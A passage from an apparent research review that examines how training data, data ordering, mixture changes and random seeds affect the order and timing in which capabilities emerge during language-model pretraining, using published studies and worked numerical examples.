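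Even if two runs have matching loss curves, they may not gain individual capabilities in the same order or at the same time. One could improve first on code and the other on names.

Like the other clocks, fractions preserve the order of emergence within one run, but choosing checkpoints by fraction can hide that order. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints are 15 billion tokens apart in a 300-billion-token run and 200 billion apart in a 4-trillion-token run. Two tasks that emerge at 40 and 90 billion tokens would appear in order in the shorter run, but would appear tied in the longer one because both emerge before its first checkpoint.

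## Differences in training data

A lower learning rate delays most of what a model learns, but a change of corpus can affect some capabilities much more than others. If one family trains on far more code than another, its models see many more examples of closing brackets but no more examples of currency names. Data is therefore the difference between families most likely to change the order in which capabilities emerge.

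A numerical example based on the frequency theory of Michaud and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose a model acquires a skill after training on a million tokens that require it. In this example, one in every 1,000 tokens of prose requires subject-verb agreement, one in 5,000 requires knowledge of currencies, and one in every 100 tokens of code requires the skill of closing brackets. The table shows when each skill would emerge, in billions of training tokens, for four invented corpora.

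| Corpus | Agreement | Brackets | Currencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% prose, 5% code | 1.05 | 2.00 | 5.26 |
| The same, plus an equal amount of useless filler | 2.11 | 4.00 | 10.53 |
| 92% prose, 8% code | 1.09 | 1.25 | 5.43 |
| 70% prose, 30% code | 1.43 | 0.33 | 7.14 |

The filler doubles the time the model takes to learn each skill, so the order stays the same. Raising the share of code from 5% to 8% makes the model learn brackets more than a third sooner, but still after agreement. Above about 9% code, it learns brackets before agreement. It always learns agreement before currencies, because both depend on prose and currencies take five times as long.

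In this simple model, changing the proportions of a training mixture can change the order in which skills emerge only if those skills draw on different parts of the mixture. A study whose tests all draw on ordinary English prose could therefore miss the effect.

Frequency probably doesn't fully explain the order of emergence. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists it alongside explanations based on imbalance between tasks and on prerequisites, so it treats the cause as unsettled. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) reports that a model can learn a skill faster from a mixture of that skill and its prerequisites than from the skill alone. Adding data for one skill might therefore make others emerge earlier too.

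How clearly the examples show a skill also affects how quickly a model learns it. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) trained image generators on objects that varied in colour and size. The models learned colour in fewer updates when the contrast between red and blue was greater, and size in fewer updates when the difference between big and small objects was larger. Models trained on two corpora with equally many examples of a skill could therefore still learn it at different speeds.

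### 67 grammar challenges on four corpora

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) is an early paper that argues for a shared order. It uses BLiMP, a test suite of 67 grammar challenges with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. One sentence in each pair contains an error, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. For example, one challenge pairs "Galileo had talked to Bell" with "This car had talked to Bell".

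The researchers trained four tiny GPT-2 models (4 layers) from different random seeds, one small GPT-2 (12 layers), and two sizes of TransformerXL, another transformer design. They trained all of these on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, and three more tiny GPT-2 models on other data, one each on web pages, subtitles and news.

Choshen and colleagues recorded each checkpoint's accuracy on all 67 challenges and correlated these profiles between models. The profiles of the four seeds already matched closely after 10,000 updates. Different architectures learn at different paces, so the researchers compared them at equal perplexity rather than after equal numbers of updates. The profiles of the tiny and small GPT-2 models then had a correlation above 0.9. TransformerXL's perplexity isn't comparable because its vocabulary is different, so the claim that it follows a similar trajectory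 rests on how the rescaled curves look.

Equal average accuracy isn't enough to produce this agreement. A tiny GPT-2 did not correlate highly with two 5-gram models even when their average accuracies were equal. Between neural models, the correlation was usually highest when their average accuracies were about equal.

Tiny GPT-2 models trained on different corpora agreed less than those trained with different seeds, so Choshen and colleagues concluded that the corpus matters more than initialization, though less so later in training. But they compared the models after equal numbers of updates. If a model learns grammar more slowly from subtitles than from Wikipedia, its profile will lag behind, and the correlation will fall even if both models learn everything in the same order. The gap would also shrink later, when both models are improving slowly. Comparing the same runs at equal average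 accuracy would show how much of the corpus effect is a difference in pace.

The researchers ran one check on whether shared data explains the agreement. They compared their tiny GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia text, with finished models from other developers. The most similar models had also trained on Wikipedia text, while the large GPT-2, trained on web pages, was the least similar. The researchers then trained a tiny GPT-2 on a replica of the large model's corpus. The large GPT-2 was still the least similar, so the difference in corpus can't account for the ranking.

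#### Profiles and emergence points

A high correlation between accuracy profiles doesn't mean the emergence points match. Suppose two models both score 0.97 and 0.95 on two easy challenges, and 0.20 on a third that misleads them. On two further challenges, A and B, the first model scores 0.82 and 0.79, and the second scores 0.79 and 0.82. The profiles have a correlation of 0.998. Yet with a threshold of 0.8, A has emerged only in the first model and B only in the second. If each model reaches the threshold on the remaining challenge at the next checkpoint, the models have learned A and B in opposite orders.

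A model that uses only word frequencies gets 7 of BLiMP's 67 challenges completely right and 8 completely wrong. Such extreme challenges can inflate the correlation between profiles, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks can inflate a rank correlation.

Some scores also get worse during training. In one challenge, always preferring "she" or "he" to "herself" or "himself" gives a perfect score, and the tiny GPT-2 did well on it at first, then got worse. A first-crossing criterion would date this as an early capability, although the model was probably following a crude rule that it later stopped using.

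The 2021 study is good evidence that the same grammar challenges are easy or hard for different neural models as they improve. It is weaker evidence about emergence order, if that means ranking the challenges by when each is learned. Since all 67 challenges test English grammar, they are also poorly suited to detecting the kind of reordering that more code in the training data might cause.

### Word statistics in OpenWebText and the Pile

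Michaelov and colleagues tracked how models predict individual words during training. Their Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the Pile. The rest were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. These include public GPT-2 models of 117 and 345 million parameters and 18 models that the researchers trained for 4,000 updates each, with six seeds each of a Pythia-style transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba is a state-space model and RWKV is a recurrent network, so neither uses ordinary attention. In total, the study covers 1,418 model checkpoints.

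The test set consists of words in natural sentences that occur in none of the training data. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts the log-probability the model gives to a word from three simple heuristics:

- the word's frequency in the corpus
- its 5-gram probability, which is how likely it is after the preceding four words, judging by counts in the corpus
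- its similarity in meaning to the words before it, measured with word vectors from a separate program

The regression coefficients go through three phases. In phase 1, the coefficient of frequency climbs steeply from about zero to its peak. The coefficient of similarity also rises, while that of 5-gram probability dips slightly below zero. In phase 2, frequency loses influence and 5-gram probability gains it. In phase 3, the coefficients change more slowly and begin to settle. All the models go through the phases in this order, whatever their architecture, size or corpus. The first two phases are a coarser view of the progression from single words to longer sequences described earlier.

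#### What "up to 98%" covers

The abstract reports that the heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour. That figure is the highest of the models' peaks, which range from 86% to 98% and come at the end of phase 1, when frequency has its greatest influence. The fit then drops sharply but stays above 50%, even for the largest models. It is below 50% only in the first 32 updates for most models and the first 128 for the smallest Pythia.

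A model is therefore most predictable when it does little more than favour common words. The largest Pythia models fit the heuristics worst in phase 3, when they also start to outperform smaller models on standard benchmarks. The capabilities whose emergence most researchers want to date probably show up mainly in behaviour that the heuristics don't explain.

#### The phases agree and their dates don't

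The phases begin at different updates in different models. Larger Pythia models generally enter them earlier than smaller ones, but the two sizes of GPT-2 show the opposite pattern. Counting tokens instead of updates widens the gap between the OpenWebText runs and Pythia. The OpenWebText runs generally enter the phases after fewer updates, and they use about 0.5 million tokens per update while Pythia uses about 2 million, so they enter the phases after less than a quarter as many tokens.

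This difference cannot be clearly attributed to the corpus, because batch size and context length also differ, as do the tokenizers of the public models. If these phases behave like induction heads, which emerge after fewer updates when batches are larger, batch size alone would probably have had the opposite effect on the number of updates. In that case, something else must be responsible, possibly the corpus or the learning rate.

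The 18 new models are better controlled because the three architectures saw the same sequences at the same updates and used the same tokenizer. From the 80th update on, the models' word log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every checkpoint, across both architectures and seeds. So when data and batches are held fixed, models with very different architectures make similar predictions after the same number of updates. There is no comparable set of models that differ only in their training corpus.

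The study is also a mild test of data differences. Michaelov and colleagues repeated their regressions with counts from the wrong corpus, using OpenWebText statistics for Pythia and Pile statistics for the rest, and the patterns hardly changed. The two corpora must therefore have similar statistics for common words in English sentences, which makes the shared order less surprising. In any corpus of natural text, single words also recur far more often than any particular five-word sequence, so the frequency theory would predict this order for almost any training corpus.

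#### Word forms before word meanings

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* compares families that differ more. The researchers tested whether Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". They also compared a word's internal representation at each checkpoint with its representation at the last one, treating similarity as a sign that the word's meaning has settled.

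| | Word forms level off | Representations level off |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 to 10 billion tokens | after 100 billion tokens |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10 to 100 billion tokens | about 2 trillion tokens |

The order of emergence is the same in both families, but the timing differs by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. Olmo 3's early checkpoints are missing, so it is impossible to compare when the two families began learning word forms.

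Different data could explain some of the gap, but the second measure, similarity to the final checkpoint, depends on where the run stops. It has to reach 1 at the end, so a longer run will tend to settle later. Pythia's plateau starts about a third of the way through its 300 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's about a third of the way through its 5.9 trillion, as one would expect if run length mattered more than the corpus. Because of this dependence on run length, the order compares an event on an absolute scale with one measured relative to the end of training.

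### The same data in a different order

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, changed the order of the data while keeping the data itself fixed. They cut the Pile into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained Pythia models on them in four orders. One was random. The others sorted the samples from low to high by the typical age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. Models of 14 to 410 million parameters trained for up to 300 billion tokens in each order. (A 1-billion-parameter model got only the random and verb-variety orders.)

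To find phases, the researchers calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which describes a run as a sequence of a few states, to the 14-million-parameter runs. With five states, the runs for all four data orders went through the same sequence of phases but differed in how long they stayed in each. Sorting by word frequency, for example, kept the models in the second phase for longer, while the other two sorted orders kept them longer in the third.

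Data order seems to change how fast training moves through the phases, by an amount that varies during training, but not the sequence of the phases. But the phases are properties of the weights, and it isn't clear which capabilities belong to which phase. Elgaar and Amiri also fitted one hidden Markov model to all the runs together, so every data order has the same five states by construction. The model could show a different route through those states, but not a phase unique to one data order.

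The final grammar scores suggest that the data order had some selective effects:

| Data order | BLiMP challenge | Accuracy compared with random order |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by verb variety | Questions with a displaced object | about 9 points higher |
| Sorted by verb variety | Causative verbs | 4 to 5 points higher |
| Sorted by word frequency | Superlative quantifiers | about 14 points lower |
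| Sorted by word frequency | Ellipsis of a noun | about 3 points lower |

These figures are averages over models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The 9-point gain came mostly from the smallest models and was absent at 410 million. Sorting by age of acquisition had no consistent effect. If a study used an absolute threshold, a 14-point difference could easily decide whether a challenge counts as emerged, and so could change its rank. Elgaar and Amiri report final accuracies, not emergence points, so their results don't show whether the order of any two challenges changed.

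Sorting the training data by a linguistic score also sorted it by source. The word-frequency order put much of the code and programming discussion early, medical abstracts in the middle, and general web pages late. A model trained in that order might have learned to close brackets unusually early, but the researchers tested grammar and general benchmarks, not bracket closing. They warn that their results don't separate the effects of linguistic difficulty from those of the changing mix of sources.

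Reversing the verb-variety order lowered accuracy for most of the run and removed the late advantage over random order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) also reports benefits from some easy-to-hard orders, mainly in the early and middle parts of training. This is compatible with sorted data speeding up learning without changing the order in which abilities emerge.

### Extra data for particular skills

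A more direct way to look for reordering is to add data that should help some capabilities and not others. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with 160-million-parameter models in the Pythia design. Some models first trained on about 30 million tokens of nested brackets of several types, and others on 164 million tokens from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a rule. All the models then trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, and the researchers tested them every ten updates.

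Both kinds of artificial data tended to make in-context repetition, the skill that induction heads provide, emerge earlier. This was still true when the researchers included the artificial tokens in the token count. But the artificial data did not consistently make pattern completion, such as supplying the next number in a list, emerge earlier. The data therefore shifted the timing of one capability relative to the other, which a uniform change in the speed of learning cannot do.

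However, this shift may not have changed the order in which abilities emerge, because in-context repetition already emerges fairly early in the original Pythia models. Baherwani and colleagues used only four seeds and caution that the timing of emergence varies a lot between seeds. In one seed, the model trained with cellular automata learned to identify the indirect object of a sentence within 5,000 updates, but the models trained from the same seed without them, or with brackets, did not.

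Their other result may also be due to the data. None of the models learned to copy a string within 5,000 updates, and the researchers suspect the cause is the web corpus, which they used because they could no longer obtain the Pile. This would fit with the weaker repetition of token pairs that others have measured in web text. The runs show only that copying takes more than 5,000 updates on that corpus.

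Two studies of procedural data, meaning data generated by simple algorithms, also find selective benefits. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular types of data improve particular algorithmic skills, and *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds benefits that extend to code and informal mathematics. If the type of procedural data determines which skills improve, different types should be able to produce different orders of emergence, although improvement in a finished model does not show when a skill emerged.

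#### Steering towards the slowest skill

Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, sped up whichever skills were furthest behind. They chose five simple question-answering skills and set a target for each, such as reducing the loss to a third of its initial value. After each short round of training, a controller compared the skills with their targets and gave those furthest behind a larger share of the next round's data. In one run of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reaching all five targets took 43 rounds with an even mixture and 12 with the controller. The slowest skill in the even mixture must therefore have reached its target in less than a third as many rounds with the controller.

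The controller's sequence of mixtures also transferred between model sizes. The researchers recorded it on the 70-million-parameter Pythia and replayed it on the 12-billion-parameter model, after three rounds of training on an even mixture to find the right starting place in the sequence. All eight large runs reached their targets and together used 39% fewer tokens than runs with even mixtures. The small and large models must therefore have had similar bottlenecks in a similar order, although they passed through these bottlenecks at different speeds.

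On a second set of skills, from a benchmark of academic subjects, replaying the small model's sequence reduced rounds by 60%. Most of that reduction disappeared when the researchers averaged the sequence into one fixed mixture or reversed it. The order of the data therefore affects when the last skill reaches its target, even when the total amount of data for each skill stays the same. Choi and colleagues optimise only when the last skill reaches its target and don't rank the other skills by when they reach theirs. Their runs are also tiny, with about 100,000 tokens in each even-mixture run of the 12-billion-parameter model, so pre-training from random weights may behave differently.

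#### When data decides whether a skill appears

The mixture can also determine whether a capability emerges at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines a grammar task that a model can approach with a rule based on either linear word order or hierarchical sentence structure. When 10% of the training sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, accuracy on new kinds of sentences, averaged across seeds, jumped from nearly 0 to 80%. Some seeds scored 80 to 100%, while others scored 0. Increasing the share of these training sentences made the hierarchical rule more likely, but some seeds still led to the linear rule even when the share was 100%.

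A change in training data can determine whether a model learns a task by its last checkpoint. This shifts the task's position in the order relative to everything the model does learn, but a study that excludes unlearned tasks would not detect the shift.

### When the mixture changes during a run

Pythia's training data is randomly shuffled, so the mixture stays roughly constant throughout training. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) points out that if the data is uniform over training, shifts in the data can't explain the order in which capabilities emerge. In that study, models learned first whether a verb takes an object, then classes of verbs with similar meanings, and then dependencies that span a relative clause. This order was consistent across training runs.

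This inference can't be made for the whole run of many newer models, because their data mixture changed during training. Elgaar and Amiri note that Llama 3's developers changed its mixture. OLMo 2 had a long pre-training stage followed by a shorter mid-training stage with a larger share of high-quality sources, and Olmo 3 added a stage for long contexts.

The point at which a training run changes its data mixture can determine which of two capabilities emerges first. Suppose a model needs 20 billion tokens of mathematical text to learn a certain kind of algebra, and mathematics makes up 0.4% of the first mixture and 20% of the second. Another capability doesn't depend on mathematics and emerges after 3.5 trillion tokens of training.

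| Mixture changes at | Mathematical text seen by then | Algebra emerges at | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion tokens | 12 billion tokens | 3.04 trillion | Algebra |
| 4 trillion tokens | 16 billion tokens | 4.02 trillion | The other capability |
| Never | — | 5 trillion | The other capability |

The run with the later change had seen more mathematics by the time of the change, but algebra still emerged second. An observer with only the two lists of dates might conclude that the models differ in how hard they find algebra, when they differ only in the developers' timetable. (The example assumes that old examples count as much as new ones. If models partly forget rare material, the later mixture would matter even more.)

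Events before the first change of mixture avoid this problem. For instance, the plots of word forms and representations for Olmo 3 cover only its first stage. For later events, a researcher could train two copies of the checkpoint from just before the change, one on the new mixture and one on the old, with the same learning-rate schedule. If a capability emerges in both at about the same time, the new data didn't cause it. The comparison would also separate the effect of the new data from that of the falling learning rate, which often accompanies it.

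### Separating a data effect on the clock from one on order

The filler in the first table of this section slows all capabilities equally, so it changes when they emerge but not their order. A change of data affects order if at least one pair of capabilities reverses. With 8% code, only brackets shift relative to the other capabilities, and they don't overtake any of them. Ranks and rank correlations therefore stay the same, so a perfect rank correlation between two families doesn't show that their data had the same effect on every capability.

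A shift in one skill's timing is harder to measure than a reversal in order, such as that of brackets and agreement, because it depends on an estimate of the run's overall pace. Going from 5% to 30% code in the table makes brackets emerge 6 times sooner and the two prose skills 1.36 times later. Averaged over the three skills on a logarithmic scale, the whole run appears about 1.5 times faster, and agreement appears delayed by a factor of 2 relative to that pace. With more code tasks in the suite, the apparent delay would be larger. A better method would be to estimate the pace from tasks that the extra code shouldn't affect directly, and then measure how far the code tasks depart from it.

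There is fairly strong evidence that training data affects how quickly capabilities emerge, though it rarely isolates data from other factors. Evidence that data shifts some capabilities more than others comes from the artificial pre-training and, less directly, from the grammar scores of models trained on sorted data. The experiments above include no reported case of the corpus reversing the order in which two ordinary capabilities emerged, but most tested skills that draw on similar English text or recorded only final scores, so they were unlikely to detect one. Liu and colleagues find a fairly consistent order across families with different data, including Amber and the more code-heavy Crystal, but those families also differ in many other ways.

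An experiment could settle whether the data mixture changes the order of emergence by training models on two mixtures with the same tokenizer, batch size and schedule, and testing them on both code and prose tasks at closely spaced checkpoints. It would need several seeds for each mixture, because the order might also reverse between two runs on the same data.

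## Variation between random seeds

Suppose a capability emerges at 6 billion tokens in one model family and at 12 billion in another. Before attributing the gap to the tokenizer or the corpus, a researcher needs to know how much the timing varies between runs of the same recipe. If changing only the random seed often doubles the number of tokens needed, seed variation is enough to explain the gap. The same applies to any difference between families that is no larger than the variation between seeds. Most public families offer one run per size, so researchers usually have to estimate this variation from other models.

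A difference between two runs must be larger than the spread across seeds suggests before it can be attributed to the model family, because random variation affects both runs. If one standard deviation across seeds is a factor of 1.5, and the logarithms of the emergence dates follow a normal distribution, the dates in two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than a factor of 3 about one time in twenty.

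Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds can also develop the same two capabilities in opposite orders, so a difference in order between families may be due to seed alone. How often the order flips depends on whether runs that develop one capability late also develop the other late, which can't be determined by looking at each capability's emergence times separately.

### Fifty Pythia runs

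*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). With the existing run at each size, this makes ten seeds per size and fifty runs, each with the usual 154 checkpoints. A new seed changes both the initial weights and the data order. The training program shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the contents of the sequences also differ between seeds.

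Most measurements were stable across seeds. Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks followed similar curves in models of the same size trained with different seeds, with most of the improvement after about 1,000 updates. Simple classifiers were also trained to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and topic, from the models' internal representations. The classifiers' scores rose quickly between about 1,000 and 10,000 updates, then mostly levelled off except in the smaller models.

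Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and their loss curves had sudden spikes. A hidden Markov model of weight statistics, like the one in the data-order experiments, divided each run into phases. The two outliers returned to earlier phases, while the other runs went through the phases in a fixed sequence. With two outliers in ten runs at that size, someone who has only one run from a family could easily mistake the effect of an unlucky seed for a property of the family.

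Seeds with similar average scores can also get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on individual questions using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 around update 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by update 10,000 and stayed there.

The study doesn't rank capabilities within each run and compare the rankings across seeds. The fixed sequence of phases can't replace that comparison, because a run must enter a phase before leaving it.

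### Scattered dates for single capabilities

Baherwani and colleagues dated four capabilities in ten runs at each of the same five sizes, presumably the same fifty runs:

- copying the last item of a repeated string of numbers
- in-context repetition, such as completing "attention" after the word has already appeared
- pattern completion in numbered lists
- indirect object identification, which means working out which of two people receives something

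They again require the correct token to be the model's most probable continuation. If a run doesn't meet this criterion at the last checkpoint, they count the capability as never having emerged.

Copying emerges at widely different points in training, even among models of the same size. The paper plots these points but gives no standard deviations. Copying never emerges in some of the smaller models, but it emerges in all ten seeds at 160 and 410 million parameters. In-context repetition appears early even in small models, whereas indirect object identification is often missing from most seeds at around 124 million parameters.

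The "all ten" result is for a single copying prompt. In a follow-up with several prompts, the researchers included only the 410-million-parameter runs that solved every prompt, and they list seven. They also found that one run can learn different copying prompts at different times. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from the choice of prompt, and using many prompts to date when each capability emerges would probably reduce it.

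Larger models acquire the capabilities earlier on average. These averages presumably leave out runs that never succeed, which would make small models look faster than they are and understate the advantage of size. An average may also not resemble any individual run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reinitialised the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 80 different seeds, then continued training on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs scored near 0 because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing.

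#### Attention heads as lottery tickets

Baherwani and colleagues trace the sudden improvements to attention patterns. They took the checkpoints just before and just after a capability emerged, and transplanted the later attention pattern of one head at a time into the earlier model. They then transplanted together the patterns of the 16 heads that had raised the probability of the correct answer most. This recovered most of the improvement, although the rest of the model still had its earlier weights. For the copying capability, two of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the token being copied.

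*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an essay about the same experiments, compares attention heads to lottery tickets. Each head might learn the useful pattern, so a model with more heads has more chances to learn it early. Experiments with small models on artificial tasks support this. On a task where each output depended on three of 16 input bits, adding heads lowered the final loss, and splitting a layer of fixed width into more heads also helped.

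The transplants are good evidence that attention patterns are the bottleneck for these tasks, but they don't show why a pattern forms sooner with one seed than with another. The paper attributes the differences to initialization, but if these are the PolyPythias runs, the data order changed as well. Separating the two causes would require some runs that vary only the initial weights and others that vary only the data order.

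Baherwani and colleagues report emergence times for each language task separately, but not how often the order of two tasks differs between seeds. They do report that different seeds learn the artificial task's 16 outputs, which are learned one at a time, in different orders. Every output depends on three input bits, so there is no obvious reason for one to be learned before another. The result shows that the seed can determine the order of equally difficult events, but it is weak evidence about whether the seed affects the order of copying and indirect object identification.

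### The probability of a reversal

In this invented example, copying typically emerges at 20,000 updates and indirect object identification at 40,000, one doubling later. The timing of each has a standard deviation across seeds of 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 1.74, so copying emerges between 11,500 and 34,800 updates in about two-thirds of runs.

If the logarithms of the dates are jointly normal, the probability that one run reverses the order is

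P = Φ(−gap / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂))

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations, r is the correlation between the two dates across seeds, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the dates are independent, r is 0 and the square root is 1.13, so P = Φ(−0.88) = 19%. If r is 0.8, the square root is 0.51 and P is 2.4%.

| Correlation across seeds | Spread specific to each event | One run reverses the order | Two runs disagree on the order |
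|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 doublings | 19% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 doublings | 11% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 doublings | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column is 2P(1 − P), the probability that exactly one of two runs reverses the typical order. When two families are compared using one run each, this is the baseline probability that they differ in the order of these two events because of seed variation alone.

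Each capability's dates have the same spread in every row. In all four cases, about one in twenty pairs of runs of the same recipe would differ by more than a factor of 4.6 in the date of copying. Variation that affects both events equally does not change their order, just as a change of clock does not.

(A correlation of 1 protects the order completely here because the two spreads are equal. With spreads of 0.4 and 1.2 doublings, a seed that makes both capabilities early makes the later one early by three times as much, and the order reverses in 11% of runs.)

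Separate spreads can mislead when one event must follow another, as with the phases in PolyPythias. In the eight stable runs at 410 million parameters, the first change of phase comes at 18,000 updates on average, with a spread of 22,600, and the second at 35,000, with a spread of 24,100. The second change always comes later because it starts from the phase that the first one leads to. If the two dates were instead independent and normally distributed, with the same averages and spreads, about 30% of runs would reverse them.

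### How much variation do capabilities share?

The two Pythia studies together suggest that much of the variation in copying between seeds is specific to copying or to a group of related capabilities. If some seeds slowed learning in general, their average accuracy and weight phases should lag too, but at 160 million parameters the last three changes of phase vary by only 800 to 1,600 updates across seeds. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* also notes that models of the same size reached similar training losses while differing greatly in their capabilities. A delay specific to one capability can change the order of emergence, because it doesn't cancel out when capabilities are compared within a run. The 410-million-parameter runs may be an exception, since their phases vary much more.

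Studies that average over many words also find little difference in pace between seeds. Michaelov and colleagues found almost indistinguishable curves for different seeds in their work on word statistics. Induction heads also start to emerge at fairly consistent points in training, and Aoyama and colleagues report tight confidence intervals for these points across three seeds. A capability that depends on several heads may not show such a narrow spread.

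*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much the predicted probabilities differed between five PolyPythias seeds at each model size. The predictions became more alike between about 16 and 256 updates, as the models learned word frequencies. They then diverged until about update 2,000, while the models were starting to use context. After that, they slowly converged again in the larger models. Models of every size went through these stages at similar times.

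Predictions diverged more between seeds for rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs, than for common words and function words. A capability that depends on rare words may therefore vary more between seeds, although Fehlauer and colleagues compare predictions at each checkpoint and don't measure when capabilities emerge.

### Order measured directly

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds on a small collection of Wikipedia articles and evaluated them every 100 updates on 96 language tests, mostly about grammar. Within each run, they ranked the 64 tests on which every model finished above chance by when the model reached 90% of its own final accuracy. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.743.

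That is strong evidence of a shared order, but many pairs of events can still occur in a different order from one run to another. If the underlying dates are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.743 means that two runs disagree on the order of about 23% of pairs. The correlation of 0.84 that Chang and colleagues found between the dates of individual tokens would mean about 18%. These figures cover all pairs, including events far apart in training, so events close together must switch order more often.

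The criterion probably adds some noise because it is a relative threshold, so a model that finishes barely above chance can meet it by guessing.

On three tests of subject-verb agreement, 46 of the 48 models followed the same order: simple sentences, then questions, then sentences with a relative clause. But they did well on sentences with a relative clause only when a nearby noun matched the verb, so the reliable order of the scores isn't the order in which the models learned three grammatical rules.

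The correlation of 0.743 is lower than the average of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues report between released models. The two comparisons use different tasks, thresholds and treatments of unlearned tasks, so this doesn't mean that families agree more than seeds do. Liu and colleagues did not include repeated seeds, so their results don't show how well two runs of one recipe would agree on the same tasks.

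#### A reanalysis of the Pythia seeds

A researcher could compute that figure from the public PolyPythias checkpoints. This would involve running the full set of tasks on all ten seeds at 410 million parameters, a size that Liu and colleagues already include, and calculating the rank correlations between seeds with the same criterion. If the correlation is 0.81 between families, differences between families add little disagreement if the correlation between seeds is 0.85, but a lot if it is 0.98.

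For the four capabilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the reanalysis is simpler:

1. Date every capability in each of the fifty runs, using many prompts per capability.
2. For each of the six pairs, count the runs in which the first comes earlier, the second comes earlier, or the checkpoints can't tell. A capability that never emerges comes after any that does.
3. At each size, correlate the logarithms of the two dates across seeds, with a method that allows for dates beyond the end of the run.

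The second step measures how often the order reverses, and the third measures how much of the variation the two capabilities share. Keeping the sizes separate matters because larger models tend to learn everything earlier, which would create a correlation even if seeds affected each capability independently.

Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of how often the order of emergence reverses. If all ten runs show the same order, the probability of a reversal could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 runs without a reversal.

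## The order of 91 tasks across four model families

The most direct comparison of emergence order between public families is the April 2026 study by Liu and colleagues. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that different models acquire skills in the same stable order, with composite skills coming after the simpler ones they combine. They found strong agreement between families when emergence means reaching a fixed score, but much weaker agreement when it means reaching a fraction of each model's own best score.

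### Models, tasks and checkpoints

The main results cover ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters:

- OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion
- Olmo 3 with 7 billion
- Amber and Crystal from LLM360, with 7 billion each
- Pythia with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion

The appendix leaves out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, so it compares 36 pairs of models where the main table compares 45.

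Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model, taken from the first trillion tokens of training, or from all 300 billion tokens for Pythia. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

The suite has 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks. Models learn each task from solved examples in the prompt, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly.

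| Task | Type | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Simple | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Gerund | Simple | run | running |
| Currency | Simple | United States | Dollar |
| Three-step arithmetic | Simple | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |
| Gerund, then uppercase | Composite | run | RUNNING |
| Spanish to English, then reverse | Composite | hola | olleh |

Some of the simple tasks come from a 1976 kit of cognitive tests for people. In one, the model must memorize and then recall 30 pairs of words and numbers. Of the 48 simple tasks the appendix lists, 29 have 30 questions or fewer.

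### From copying to multistep reasoning

In the main analysis, a task emerges at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds 0.8. Copying emerges first, and models also learn early to identify whom a pronoun refers to in an easy sentence. String operations, such as changing the case of a letter, come next, followed by plurals and gerunds. Translation and other tasks that depend on knowledge come later. Multistep arithmetic, complex reasoning and many of the composites come last.

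The rank correlation between two models' task orders ranges from 0.64, for Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B, to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81 over the 45 pairs. That is substantial agreement for models that differ so much in tokenizer, corpus, batch size and schedule. But the checkpoints are too far apart to reveal much about the order of the earliest tasks, because all the tasks a model learns before its first tested checkpoint are tied.

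### Fixed scores and fractions of the best score

The choice of criterion affects agreement more than anything else in the study.

| A task emerges when accuracy | Pairs | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exceeds 0.8 (main analysis) | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| exceeds 0.5 | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
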